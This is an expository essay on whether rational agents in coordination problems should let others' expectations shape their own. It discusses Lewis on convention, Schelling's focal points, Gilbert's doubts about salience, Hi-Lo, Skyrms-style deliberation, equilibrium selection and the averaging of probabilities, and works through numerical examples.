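# Whether rational agents should let others' expectations shape their own in coordination problems

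## Coordination problems and the expectations they turn on

In a coordination problem, two or more agents each want their choice to fit the others' choices, and more than one combination of choices would fit. Drivers who share a road face such a problem, because everyone is safe if all keep left and equally safe if all keep right. So do traders settling on what to accept as money. Economists and philosophers study these problems with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

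Two simple cases illustrate most of the difficulty. In the first, two strangers walk towards each other down a corridor, and each can step to his own right or his own left. If both step right or both step left, they pass; otherwise they block each other and have to try again. In the second, two friends, Anna and Ben, lose each other in the crowd at a street market and have no phones. Each can go to the entrance or to the clock tower, and each wants only to be where the other is. The people in each case have no conflict of interest, but neither can tell what to do without some idea of what the other will do, so they need to work out what to expect of each other.

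People in a corridor mostly pass each other without discussing who will go which way. The philosopher Mariam Thalos (1999) observes in *Units of Decision* that we pass hundreds if not thousands of strangers like this every day, and she calls this kind of success the most perplexing of all social phenomena. The puzzle may not be obvious until one tries to derive the success from what each walker wants and believes.

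### Best replies and equilibria

The simplest model is a matching game. Two players who cannot communicate each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they name the same side. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first player's payoff (a measure of how much that player wants the outcome) and the second is the second player's.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
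|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An expectation here is a degree of belief about what someone will do, although in everyday speech "what they expect of me" can also mean what they demand of me. Suppose the first player believes with probability p that the other will name heads. Naming heads then has an expected payoff of p, and naming tails 1 − p. An agent's best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the agent expects of the others. The first player's best reply is therefore heads when p is above one half and tails when p is below it.

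An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest, so nobody could have gained by changing only their own choice. (Heads, heads) and (tails, tails) are both equilibria. The third is for both players to toss a coin, because every choice does equally well against a coin-tosser. But coin-tossers match only half the time, so each gets an average of one half, compared with 1 if they matched reliably.

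The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used this structure to define a coordination problem. He required that the agents' interests mostly coincide and that there be at least two equilibria in which each agent strictly prefers his choice to any other he could have made, and nobody would have been better off if any single agent, himself or someone else, had acted differently. Requiring at least two equilibria matters because if one choice were best whatever the others did, as confessing is in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could ignore what the others were going to do.

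How confident an agent must be about the other's choice depends on the payoffs. In the matching game, anything over one half is enough. In one of Lewis's examples, matching on option one gives both players 3, and matching on option two gives both 1. If the first player takes option one while the second takes option two, both lose 26; the opposite mismatch gives both 0. For the first player, option one is worth 3p − 26(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the other takes option one, and option two is worth 1 − p. Option one is better only if p exceeds 0.9, so a first player who is 80 per cent confident that the other will take option one should still take the safer option two.

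When many agents are involved, they may be unable to reach the required confidence. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep whatever he receives if even one does not. If each of the other 999 were 99 per cent certain to pay, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them paid would be only about 1 in 23,000, so Lewis would keep his $10.

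The corridor, the market and the matching game are cases of pure coordination, in which the agents have no conflict of interest over the outcomes. In mixed-motive coordination, everyone wants to match, but they disagree about which match is best. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), made the matching game mixed-motive by changing the prizes. If both players name heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2; if both name tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3; if they differ, neither gets anything. Two players who choose at random average $1.25 each, so both do better with a reliable match, even the one who gets only $2.

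### The circle

Anna should go to the entrance if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to go there. Ben wants to be where she is, so he will go there if he thinks the same of her. To predict what Ben will do, Anna has to work out what he expects her to do. But if Ben reasons as she does, he forms that expectation by working out what she expects him to do, which is what she was trying to work out.

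Rationality and a shared wish to meet do not determine where Anna and Ben should go, and thinking harder does not help. Let p be Anna's probability that Ben goes to the entrance, and q be Ben's probability that Anna does. If each is sure that the other is rational and wants only to meet, then, leaving ties aside, p is Anna's probability that q is above one half, and q is Ben's probability that p is above one half. Both conditions hold when p = q = 1, in which case both go to the entrance, and when p = q = 0, in which case both go to the clock tower. If Anna also considers what Ben thinks she thinks he will do, the same two solutions remain.

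Lewis gave these layers their usual names. A first-order expectation about something is an ordinary expectation about it, a second-order expectation is an expectation about someone else's first-order expectation, and so on. Anna's belief that Ben believes she will go to the entrance is a second-order expectation about her own action. If she has this expectation, she can reason that Ben wants to meet her and is tolerably rational, so he will probably go to the entrance, and she should too. A third-order or fourth-order expectation would lead to a choice in the same way, but with more steps and more assumptions about each person's wishes and rationality.

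Lewis called this replicating the other's reasoning, and he stressed that the two people do not interact during it. Each works out alone what follows from the beliefs they already have, including beliefs about the other person, who is doing the same. He thought we rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and that any ordinary situation that could justify a high-order expectation would also justify low-order ones directly. Having several orders of expectation adds redundancy. If Anna's first-order, second-order and third-order expectations all favour the entrance, each gives her a separate reason to go there. But replication has to start from an expectation that has some other source.

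The obvious way to form matching expectations is to talk. If Anna and Ben had agreed that morning to meet at the entrance in case they got separated, each would have heard the other say it and seen the other hear it, so their expectations would have matched at several orders. On Lewis's account, they would not even have needed to promise, because once each had led the other to expect them at the entrance, going there would have been in each one's own interest.

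### Common knowledge

An open agreement of this kind comes close to what philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, both know that, and so on indefinitely. Private knowledge is weaker, because both know the fact but neither knows that the other does. In a standard example, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and be routed if one attacks alone. The first general sends a messenger with the hour of attack but cannot be sure that the message arrived. The second therefore sends back a confirmation, but cannot be sure that it arrived. Each further message adds one layer of knowledge, but no finite number of messages produces common knowledge.

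People cannot hold in mind an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that they instead treat an openly witnessed event as "out there" for everyone, and work out the layers of belief only when they need them. In the paper's second study, 57 participants watched cartoons of two security guards who both see a coffee spill in a library, either in plain view of each other or each unaware of the other. Participants then read a sentence with eighteen layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes", which nobody could follow, and chose which of three commentators had judged it correctly. When the guards had seen the spill together, 89.5 per cent chose the commentator who said that the knowledge extended through every layer. When each guard had seen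 it privately, 17.5 per cent did, although the correct figure was zero, so some participants also attributed common knowledge to guards who lacked it. The study measured what people attribute to cartoon characters and did not ask them to coordinate on anything.

In an earlier experiment, Thomas and colleagues (2014) had participants choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they would receive only if the partner also chose to work together. More participants chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both, or when each had learned them separately.

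A choice to coordinate can be rational without common knowledge, although De Freitas and colleagues call it necessary for coordination. In the matching game, a player who chooses heads needs only a hunch that the other player is slightly more likely to choose heads than tails. The generals need much more confidence in each other because a lone attack is ruinous, but even they may not need the full infinite hierarchy. *Beyond unison* (2026), a paper on joint music-making, cites formal work on "common p-belief", in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. When p is close to 1, this supports nearly the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

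Anna and Ben can have perfect common knowledge of their whole situation, including the two places, their wishes and their good sense, and still have no reason to prefer the entrance to the clock tower. In the work experiment, the joint project could pay both partners more than working alone, so publicity about the payoffs gave them something to converge on. At the market, the two meeting places are equally good, so something other than the payoffs has to break the tie.

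### Focal points

Schelling's answer was that people look for an option that stands out, and expect each other to do the same. In his version of the market example, a man loses his wife in a department store. Asking where he would go in her place doesn't help him, because she is also trying to predict where he will go. They both have to find a spot so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious. Such an option is now called a focal point.

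Schelling tried the idea on acquaintances, a sample he described as unscientific. He told them that they had to meet someone in New York City, with no place arranged and no way of communicating, and that the other person had received the same instructions. An absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked to guess the hour as well. Schelling suspected that the choice of place reflected where he had found his respondents, in New Haven, Connecticut. In the plain matching game, 36 people named heads and 6 named tails. Two people drawn at random from such a group would match about three times in four, compared with one in two if they tossed coins. When asked to write down any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

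Noon is not inherently a better time to meet than eleven. As Schelling put it, a solution is correct if enough people think so. Almost anything can be a clue to it, such as precedent, symmetry, a pun, or what the parties know about each other. Uniqueness matters a great deal. A store's lost-property office is a good meeting place unless the store has several. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

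More surprisingly, focal points also influenced people whom they disadvantaged. In the game with unequal prizes, 16 of 22 A's named heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although B does better on tails. Heads was the B's best reply to what the A's did, and if everyone had held out for $3, no one would have received anything. The gain was modest, however, and went almost entirely to the A's. When these A's and B's are paired at random, they match about 58 per cent of the time. The A's average $1.66 and the B's $1.25, which is what the B's would have averaged if everyone had tossed coins.

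Schelling concluded that the less favoured party often accepts the worse share "simply because he knows that the other will expect him to". In another variant, one parachutist knew where the other had landed, the second did not know where the first was, and both knew this. Nearly all the players in the informed position walked the whole way, because the other player could not be expected to move.

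### Precedent and convention

Lewis pointed to an easier source of matching expectations for problems that people have faced before. If Anna and Ben lost each other last week and happened to meet at the entrance, the entrance now stands out because it worked. Each may be inclined to repeat what succeeded, may expect the other to be so inclined, or may expect the other to expect this of them. Any of these gives some reason to go back, and replication can strengthen it. How the first meeting came about makes no difference. Even a made-up story about two people who met at the entrance would work if both had heard it and each expected the other to remember it.

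A precedent becomes a convention when enough people follow it often enough. By Lewis's first, admittedly rough definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring coordination problem is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or both waited, they were not reconnected. Residents soon settled on having the original caller ring back. As people did this, others came to expect it, and that expectation led to more conformity. The practice lasted for about a decade, until the exchange abolished the cut-off.

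Precedent can be ambiguous, because every new situation resembles the old one in many respects. Suppose that yesterday I telephoned you, the line failed, and I rang back. Today you telephone me and the line fails again. Should I ring back, because I did so yesterday, or should you, because you made the original call? Lewis thought we manage because we mostly notice the same resemblances and ignore the same others, and because a run of varied precedents rules out all but one reading. That we notice the same resemblances is a fact about human minds, which the logic of the problem does not guarantee. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert goes further and denies that salience or precedent gives a rational agent any reason to conform.

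On Lewis's account, Anna's expectation of Ben can rest partly on what she thinks he expects of her, and his on what he thinks she expects of him. Few people would object to her using his expectations as evidence, as she might use a timetable to predict a train. But Ben, unlike a train, is trying to fit his movements to hers, and she may have no basis for predicting what he will do apart from what he expects. Suppose she had settled on the clock tower but now believes he expects her at the entrance. Prudence here means rationality in the service of an agent's own aims, whatever those are; on Thalos's account, it determines the means and never the aims. Anna's aim is to meet Ben. Does prudence permit her, or even require her, to let his expectation change her own? And if she does, has she given up some of her autonomy, her control over her own thought and action?

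## Why predicting the other agent may give no reason to act

If Anna could always predict what Ben will do and choose her best reply, she would have little need to let his expectations shape hers. The case for doing so therefore starts from the claim that prediction can fail even between people who reason perfectly, because they may know nothing that makes one choice more likely than another. Gilbert has argued for this claim, and several theorists have tried to show that rational agents have more grounds for prediction than she allows.

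### The kidnapped strangers

In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) imagines that a kidnapper has put two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. The kidnapper tells them both that each must press a button at 12.15, and that they will go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. He then plays the radio in both cells, and they hear that the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food at the President's birthday party will be red. Red now stands out to both of them, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

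Most people would press red. Gilbert asks whether Sally has a reason to press it if she and Joe are rational in the game-theoretic sense. Such agents use all the relevant information, reason without mistakes, act on the balance of reasons, and try to do as well as possible by their own rankings of the outcomes. It is common knowledge between Sally and Joe that they are both rational in this sense and that red stands out. Nothing else bears on the decision.

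Gilbert argues that Sally faces the same circle as Anna and Ben. She should press red if Joe will, but he is wondering the same about her, so working through his reasoning only leads her back to her own question. Probabilities do not help either, because the expected payoff of red depends on how likely Joe is to press it, and she has no reason to think he is more likely to press red than blue. She could start with a high probability for red, but Gilbert notes that she might just as well start with a high probability for another colour. The threat of death does not help her choose either, because however bad a mismatch is, her best reply is the colour Joe is most likely to press, and she does not know which one that is.

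The philosopher Jane Heal argued that salience does give a reason. She reasoned that Sally and Joe can match only if they single out one colour, and red is the only colour singled out for them, so each has a reason to choose it. Gilbert replies that "singling out" has two meanings. It can mean that Sally and Joe each see red as the colour they have reason to press, which would solve their problem, or only that red is conspicuous, which is all they know from the radio. To conclude from this that they have reason to press red, they would need to know that people tend to choose what is conspicuous, and Heal wanted to do without that premise.

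David Gauthier, another philosopher, suggested that the two could redescribe their choice. Instead of four colours, each would see two options, pressing red because it stands out or picking a colour at random. If a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, they get 1 when both press red, and an average of one quarter when either or both pick at random. Pressing red is never worse than picking at random, and it is better if the other person presses red too. But Joe can still press blue however Sally describes the situation to herself, and she has a reason to adopt the new description only if she expects him to adopt it. Both would benefit if both adopted it, but that gives her no reason to adopt it alone, because she cannot make him adopt it by doing so herself.

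Gilbert also considers a version of the story in which the only radio item says that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red would then stand out more than ever, but only because neither will press it. Gilbert finds it hard to believe that this kind of salience gives even a weak reason to press red. A defender of salience could answer that the phobia cancels a reason people normally have, so this case is less decisive than the circularity in Sally's reasoning.

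Gilbert (1990) argues in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* that precedent does not help either. Anna and Ben may both remember meeting at the entrance last week, but neither can infer from that memory alone what the other will do. Gilbert concludes that rational expectations may require the kind of commitments people make in agreements. She thinks a social convention would be enough if it is a principle that people hold as a group, not merely one that each of them happens to follow.

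### Hi-Lo and the hyperrational agent

Sally's four colours are equally good. The Hi-Lo game tests whether the difficulty disappears when one match is plainly better than the other. *Initiating Coordination* (Weirich, 2007) uses the following payoffs.

| | Second player: High | Second player: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the first player's probability that the second will choose High. The first player's expected payoff is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better whenever p is above one third. But the players have no basis for even that much confidence. Each has a reason to choose High only if there is a reason to expect the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position. Caring about each other would not help. As Gold and Colman (2018) point out in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice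 of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so the table stays the same however much weight each gives to the other's payoff.

Game theorists argue that if only one combination of choices is rational, it must be an equilibrium. Each player could work out what the other would do, and if the combination were not an equilibrium, at least one of them would choose differently. But (Low, Low) and (High, High) are both equilibria, so this argument doesn't rule out either.

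Gold and Colman reject one argument for choosing High. With no evidence either way, the first player might think that the second is equally likely to choose High or Low. High would then have an expected payoff of 1 and Low one half, so he should choose High. Gold and Colman object that the second player can follow this argument too. She would foresee his choice and certainly choose High herself, which contradicts the assumption that she is equally likely to do either. The contradiction shows that this assumption cannot be his final belief about her, but not that it is a bad starting point, because correcting it only strengthens the case for High.

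Weirich uses the philosopher Howard Sobel's term "hyperrational" for agents who respond only to the utility of their options. Habit, precedent and focal points affect them only by changing an option's utility. Such an agent moves towards an equilibrium only if the others do, so when two of them meet, neither moves first. A hyperrational player could not even take a pill that would make him choose High. By definition he does nothing to make High more likely unless High already maximises his utility, and it does so only if the other player is going to choose it.

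Weirich regards this as a defect of hyperrational agents that fully rational agents need not share. A fully rational agent can form an intention because having it will do some good, even if he has no prior reason to prefer the act itself. Buridan's ass, stuck between two equally good piles of hay, would benefit from settling on either one. In Hi-Lo, if the second player foresees that the first intends to choose High, her best reply is High, which gives the first player a reason to carry out his intention. Weirich compares this to a contestant's confidence that she will win, when it makes her perform well enough to win.

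All of this depends on the second player foreseeing the first player's intention. Weirich suggests that the first player may have announced it before the game, or that the second may know him to be someone who takes the initiative. Weirich acknowledges that he assumes such knowledge without explaining how the players acquire it. Sally knows nothing of this kind about Joe, and Gilbert can accept that people who have such knowledge can coordinate.

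*Coordination and Hyperrationality* (2018) answers Gilbert more directly. It argues that fully rational agents may coordinate without jointly accepting a principle, by making use of what rationality permits. Gilbert's result is therefore easy to overstate. When Anna has no more reason to go to one place than to the other, rationality permits either, so she can walk to the entrance without being irrational. But rationality also permits Ben to go to either place, and she cannot work out from this where he will go.

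### Learning from the past

Lewis suggested that people tend to choose what stands out when they have no stronger ground for choosing, and that they can expect this of each other. He did not claim that salience is a reason in itself, and Gilbert takes herself to be defending his position. If Sally and Joe each believe that the other tends to choose what stands out, both have a good reason to press red, even if neither has the tendency. Gilbert finds this possibility disturbing because everyone would be acting for a reason while believing that everyone else was acting on an unreasoned tendency.

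The belief could come from ordinary induction. If Anna has often seen people go back to where they last met, she can expect Ben to do the same. Gilbert rules this out by stipulating that Sally knows nothing about how people like Joe usually behave. That is fair for Gilbert's purpose, which is to find out whether reason alone could produce the tendency to choose the salient option. But it limits what Gilbert's result implies for Anna, because Anna has relevant experience of other people, and a perfect reasoner uses all relevant information.

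Even perfectly rational agents can learn from precedent. If Anna knows that Ben responds only to utility, she may put last week's meeting down to luck, but luck becomes a poor explanation as successes accumulate. Two people who tossed coins to choose between two places would meet ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. After ten such meetings, Anna would have good evidence that something was drawing Ben to the places where she goes. Once she expects him at the entrance, going there maximises her utility, so she can go while remaining perfectly rational.

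Induction may itself depend on salience, however, because precedents are ambiguous unless people notice the same resemblances. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden draws on Hume, whose *Treatise* he regards as partly a work of cognitive psychology. If he is right that induction rests on salience, it is hard to accept induction as rational while dismissing salience as mere psychology. Gilbert also makes a comparison with Hume, but uses it to question whether salience gives us a reason to act. Hume held that the mind projects its own habits of expectation onto the world and mistakes them for necessary connections. She suggests that we may likewise feel an unreasoned pull towards the salient option and mistake it for a requirement of reason.

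### Starting with a guess

Another way out of the circle is to give the agents some initial expectations and let them reason from there. Brian Skyrms developed this idea in a 1990 book, and Pacuit (2012) explains it in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*. Each player starts with a probability for each of her own options, which represents how inclined she is to take it, and with probabilities for what the other player will do. She calculates the expected payoff of each option and shifts some probability towards any option that is better than her current mixture. She knows that the other player has just done the same, so she works through his calculation too and updates her probabilities for his choice. Both players repeat this until their probabilities stop changing, rather than taking the best option after the first round, because further deliberation may give them information that changes their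 minds.

One version of the rule measures how far each option's expected payoff exceeds that of the current mixture, counting any shortfall as zero. If this excess is c for a given option with probability p, and C is the sum of the excesses for all the options, the new probability is

(k × p + c) / (k + C),

where k is a measure of caution. The larger k is, the more slowly the player changes her mind.

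Pacuit works through the first round of an example that would fit Anna and Ben if they disagreed about where to meet. Suppose meeting at the entrance is worth 2 to Anna and 1 to Ben, meeting at the clock tower is worth 1 to Anna and 2 to Ben, and missing each other is worth 0 to both. Anna starts with a probability of 0.2 of going to the entrance, Ben starts with 0.4, and k is 10.

For Anna, the entrance is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the clock tower 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Her current mixture is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is 0.16 less than the entrance. Her new probability of going to the entrance is (2 + 0.16) / 10.16, or about 0.213. For Ben, the clock tower is worth 1.6 and his current mixture 1.04, which is 0.56 less. His probability of going to the entrance therefore falls to 4 / 10.56, or about 0.379. Continuing the calculation gives these results.

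| Rounds completed | Anna's probability of the entrance | Ben's probability of the entrance | Better option for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | Entrance |
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.379 | Entrance |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.360 | Entrance |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.344 | Entrance |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.329 | Clock tower |

At first Anna leans a little more towards the entrance each round. But Ben expects her to go to the clock tower, which he prefers anyway, so he moves steadily towards it. After the fourth round, his probability of going to the entrance has dropped below one third. From then on Anna also does better at the clock tower, and both end up there. If she had acted on her first calculation, she would have gone to the wrong place. She changed her mind because she worked out how Ben would respond to his own expectation about her, so Skyrms's method already lets one person's expectations affect another's,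 as data in a calculation.

Skyrms proved that this kind of deliberation comes to rest exactly at the Nash equilibria. His proof assumes that the players start with the same probabilities, that they revise them using a suitable rule and by working through each other's calculations, and that all of this is common knowledge. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. In Hi-Lo, players who both start with a probability of one half for High move towards High. If both start at one quarter, they move towards Low, and at exactly one third they stay where they are. In the plain matching game, players who start at one half never move, because neither option is better than the mixture. Deliberation can turn a slight leaning into a firm expectation, but it does not explain where the leaning comes from.

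Thalos objects that the method requires the players to know a great deal about each other, even when one option stands out. It can't guide them unless they have initial probabilities and it is common knowledge what those probabilities are and what definite rule the players use to revise them. For example, both players of the matching game may know that heads comes to mind first for most people, but have no reason to think that the other is more likely to choose it.

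Suppose that in Hi-Lo, Anna assumes that both players start at one half, and Ben assumes that both start at one quarter. Both follow the method correctly, but she chooses High and he chooses Low. Pacuit, in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, likewise concludes that the rational outcomes of a game depend on the players' initial beliefs, the rules they use to revise their inclinations, and what they commonly know about the process. Thalos's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that deliberation will lead any two rational people to coordinate. It is weaker against Anna's use of the method to make her own choice. She only needs to think Ben is more than one third likely to choose High for it to be sensible for her to choose it too, and he doesn't need to know she thinks this.

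### Selecting an equilibrium by rule

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory that would select one equilibrium in every game, so that rational players who knew the theory would know what to expect. Harsanyi had earlier devised the tracing procedure, which he described as "an intellectual process of convergent expectations". It follows a path through a continuous series of related games, each with only one equilibrium, and arrives at a single equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi meant the procedure to represent how rational players bring their expectations together, though Pacuit doubts that it is best understood as a model of their deliberation.

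Harsanyi and Selten also used two standards for comparing equilibria, which can conflict, as in a version of the stag hunt by the economist Robert Aumann. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag together is payoff dominant, meaning it is better for both than any other outcome. Hunting hares is risk dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safer choice for someone unsure what the other will do. A hunter should hunt the stag only if he is more than seven-eighths certain that his partner will.

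For cases like this, Harsanyi and Selten added the principle that rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. This also yields (High, High) in Hi-Lo. In the postscript to their 1988 book, however, they acknowledged that risk dominance and payoff dominance rest on different ideas of rationality. Risk dominance extends the individual's pursuit of expected utility to games. Payoff dominance relies on collective rationality, because it assumes that rational people will cooperate in their common interest if conditions allow. This was a significant concession, because they had hoped to derive coordination from individual rationality. Team reasoning, in which each player asks what "we" should do, is based on collective rationality.

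According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten regarded the payoff-dominance principle as a temporary expedient, and Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by Aumann's argument about the stag hunt. If one hunter tells his partner that he will hunt the stag, she learns nothing about what he will do, because he would want her to hunt the stag even if he planned to hunt hares. A hare hunter gets 8 if his partner hunts the stag and 7 if she hunts hares. Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who planned to choose Low would lose by persuading the other to choose High. But even in Hi-Lo, the principle is only a claim that rational players choose High, and it gives neither player a reason to expect the other to do so.

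### What people do when they try to match

Gold and Colman report that, despite this problem, virtually everyone chooses High in experiments with Hi-Lo. It is harder to explain how people match when the options are equally good. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied this in *The Nature of Salience* by comparing people told only to pick an answer with people told to match a partner. The two groups should answer alike if people match only because the same answers occur to everyone, but differently if people look for an answer that their partners will also be looking for.

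Schelling thought that people who simply pick a number may write down a favourite, but that people who are trying to match will look for the most clearly unique number and settle on 1. If people chose 1 as often as his acquaintances did, two people drawn at random would both write it about one time in six, which is high for a question with unlimited answers. Mehta and colleagues found cases that supported his conjecture.

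Their experiment does not refute Gilbert. She starts from Schelling's results and accepts that people tend to choose what stands out, but she asks whether they have a reason to, given only that everyone is rational. Observing what people do cannot answer that question. She suggests that we may simply be made so that the salient option attracts us, and that once we know others are made the same way, we have every reason to go along with the attraction. The comparison between picking and matching does count against her further suggestion that we then act blindly, because someone who gives up a favourite number to write 1 is thinking about what the other person will do. But this thinking relies on a belief about which answers other people find obvious, and Gilbert argues that nobody can deduce that belief from rationality alone.

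The experiment can also give people a reason they would otherwise lack. If Sally had read about it and took Joe to be an ordinary person, she would have evidence that he would press red, and so a good reason to press it herself. Knowing only that he was perfectly rational would not give her that reason.

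## What it means to be open to another's expectations

If Anna cannot work out where Ben will go from rationality alone, she needs to know something about Ben himself, and an obvious thing to find out is what he expects of her. Openness is a standing readiness to let others' expectations change one's own expectations or choices. Ben's expectation could change Anna's expectations or choices in at least five ways, and an argument for one may not support the others.

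| Form of openness | What Anna does with Ben's expectation |
|---|---|
| Evidence | She uses it to predict what he will do. |
| Averaging | She moves her own probability towards his by a fixed weight. |
| Perspective-taking | She looks at the situation as he sees it and works out what he would expect from there. |
| Deference | She lets it settle what she does, whatever else she believes. |
| Demand | She treats it as a claim on her that she has reason to meet. |

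### Evidence

Suppose Anna thinks Ben is equally likely to go to the entrance or the clock tower. A stallholder then tells her that Ben came by and seemed to expect her at the entrance. Ben wants to be where she is, so this is evidence that he is going there. Say she would hear such a report 90 per cent of the time if he were heading for the entrance, and 20 per cent of the time if he were heading for the clock tower, because he might have changed his mind or the stallholder might have misheard. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that he is going to the entrance:

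(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82, approximately.

Anna should therefore go to the entrance. The two likelihoods determine how much she should change her expectation. If the stallholder would have told her the same thing wherever Ben was going, she should not change it at all.

Few people would reject this kind of openness. Gilbert can accept it, because she objected that Sally lacked such evidence about Joe. Even Weirich's hyperrational agents would use the stallholder's report, since it changes the expected payoff of each option.

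Using someone's expectation as evidence does not always mean doing what they expect. A goalkeeper who expects a shot to the left will dive left, so a striker who knows this will shoot right. Anna, reasoning the same way, goes where Ben expects her only because they both want to meet.

Being open to another's expectations can also help people coordinate when their interests partly conflict. Sugden (1998), in *Normative expectations*, describes a bridge on his way to work that is too narrow for two vehicles to pass. There are no priority signs, but drivers follow what he calls the first-on rule: when two vehicles approach from opposite ends, the nearer one keeps its speed and the other gives way. He thinks drivers follow the rule mainly because both suffer if they meet in the middle, whoever backs off. Each driver does best to give way if she expects the other to keep going, and to keep going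 if she expects the other to give way. So if the driver further from the bridge sees that the nearer one is counting on her to stop, she has a good reason to stop, even if she would rather go first and feels she owes him nothing.

The disagreement begins when an agent gives another's expectation some influence beyond its value as evidence of what the other will do.

### Averaging

Ann and Bob are strangers walking toward each other in a corridor. Ann assigns a probability of 0.9 to the statement "people here keep left", and Bob assigns it 0.3. If each acts on their own estimate, Ann keeps left, Bob keeps right, and they block each other.

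The statistician Morris DeGroot, in 1974, and the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, studied a simple rule for bringing such figures together. Each person gives a weight to everyone in the group, including themselves. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and pⱼ is person j's current probability, then person i's new probability is

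wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ.

If Ann and Bob each give their own expectation and the other's equal weight, both arrive at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Both now keep left, and they pass. They pass because Bob changed his mind, since Ann would have kept left anyway. If only Ann had averaged, they would still have blocked each other.

The rule applies only when both people have given a probability to the same statement. Anna's expectation is about where Ben will go, and his is about where she will go, so they can't average their probabilities. Ann and Bob can average theirs because both are about the local custom.

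With unequal weights, one round of averaging may leave a gap. Suppose Ann starts at 0.9 and Bob at 0.3. Ann gives her own figure a weight of 0.8 and Bob's 0.2, while Bob gives Ann's 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one round she is at 0.78 and he is at 0.54. A second round with the same weights brings them to 0.732 and 0.636, and after many rounds both settle at 0.7. Ann's original figure then counts for two-thirds of the result and Bob's for one-third. If she had given her own figure a weight of 0.95, it would have counted for eight-ninths, so a person gains influence by giving the other less weight. Lehrer and Wagner showed that repeated averaging leads to agreement under fairly weak conditions, although two people who each give all the weight to the other just swap figures every round.

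#### When better information justifies the weights

One possible reason to move towards someone else's figure is that they have evidence you lack. Suppose Ann has watched 30 people pass in these corridors, of whom 27 kept left, and Bob has watched 10 others, of whom 3 kept left. Together they have seen 30 out of 40 keep left, or 0.75. Averaging their separate figures, 0.9 and 0.3, gives the same answer if both of them weight Ann's by three-quarters and Bob's by one-quarter, which are their shares of the observations. Equal weights would be right only if they had watched equal numbers of people.

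In this example the weights have a clear meaning, but averaging can go wrong when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose Ann and Bob want to know whether the building has an official keep-left rule. Both start at one half, and then independent pieces of evidence take Ann to 0.7 and Bob to 0.8. Her odds are 7 to 3 and his are 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, they pool their evidence by multiplying these odds, which gives 28 to 3, or a probability of about 0.90. An average always falls within the range of the original figures, and with equal weights it would be 0.75. Bob would then become less confident, even though Ann's evidence supports what he already believed.

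Ann can take Bob seriously without averaging his probability with hers. She could ask him what he has seen and revise her probability in light of his answer. Lehrer and Wagner argued that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which looks dogmatic, but this assumes that averaging is the only way to take other people seriously.

Repeating the procedure is harder to justify as a way of gaining information. Once Ann has taken account of Bob's figure, he changes it only because he has taken account of hers, so if she moves again, she risks counting the same evidence twice. Lehrer and Wagner offered another interpretation, in which each round uses a different kind of judgement. The first weights reflect who knows about corridors, the next reflect who is good at recognising those people, and so on. The early steps make sense, since Ann may reasonably trust someone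 because a good judge of experts does. But people soon become unable to make such judgements, which the calculation still requires.

#### When the value of agreeing justifies the weights

Ann and Bob may have told each other everything they know and still disagree, but they could have a reason to move closer simply because they want their choices to match. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) studies a model in which each person chooses a number and wants it to be close both to an uncertain quantity and to the numbers other people choose. The penalty for missing a target grows with the square of the distance, so each person's best reply is a weighted average of what they expect the targets to be. The weights on other people's choices measure how much each person cares about matching each of the others, rather than how much they trust them.

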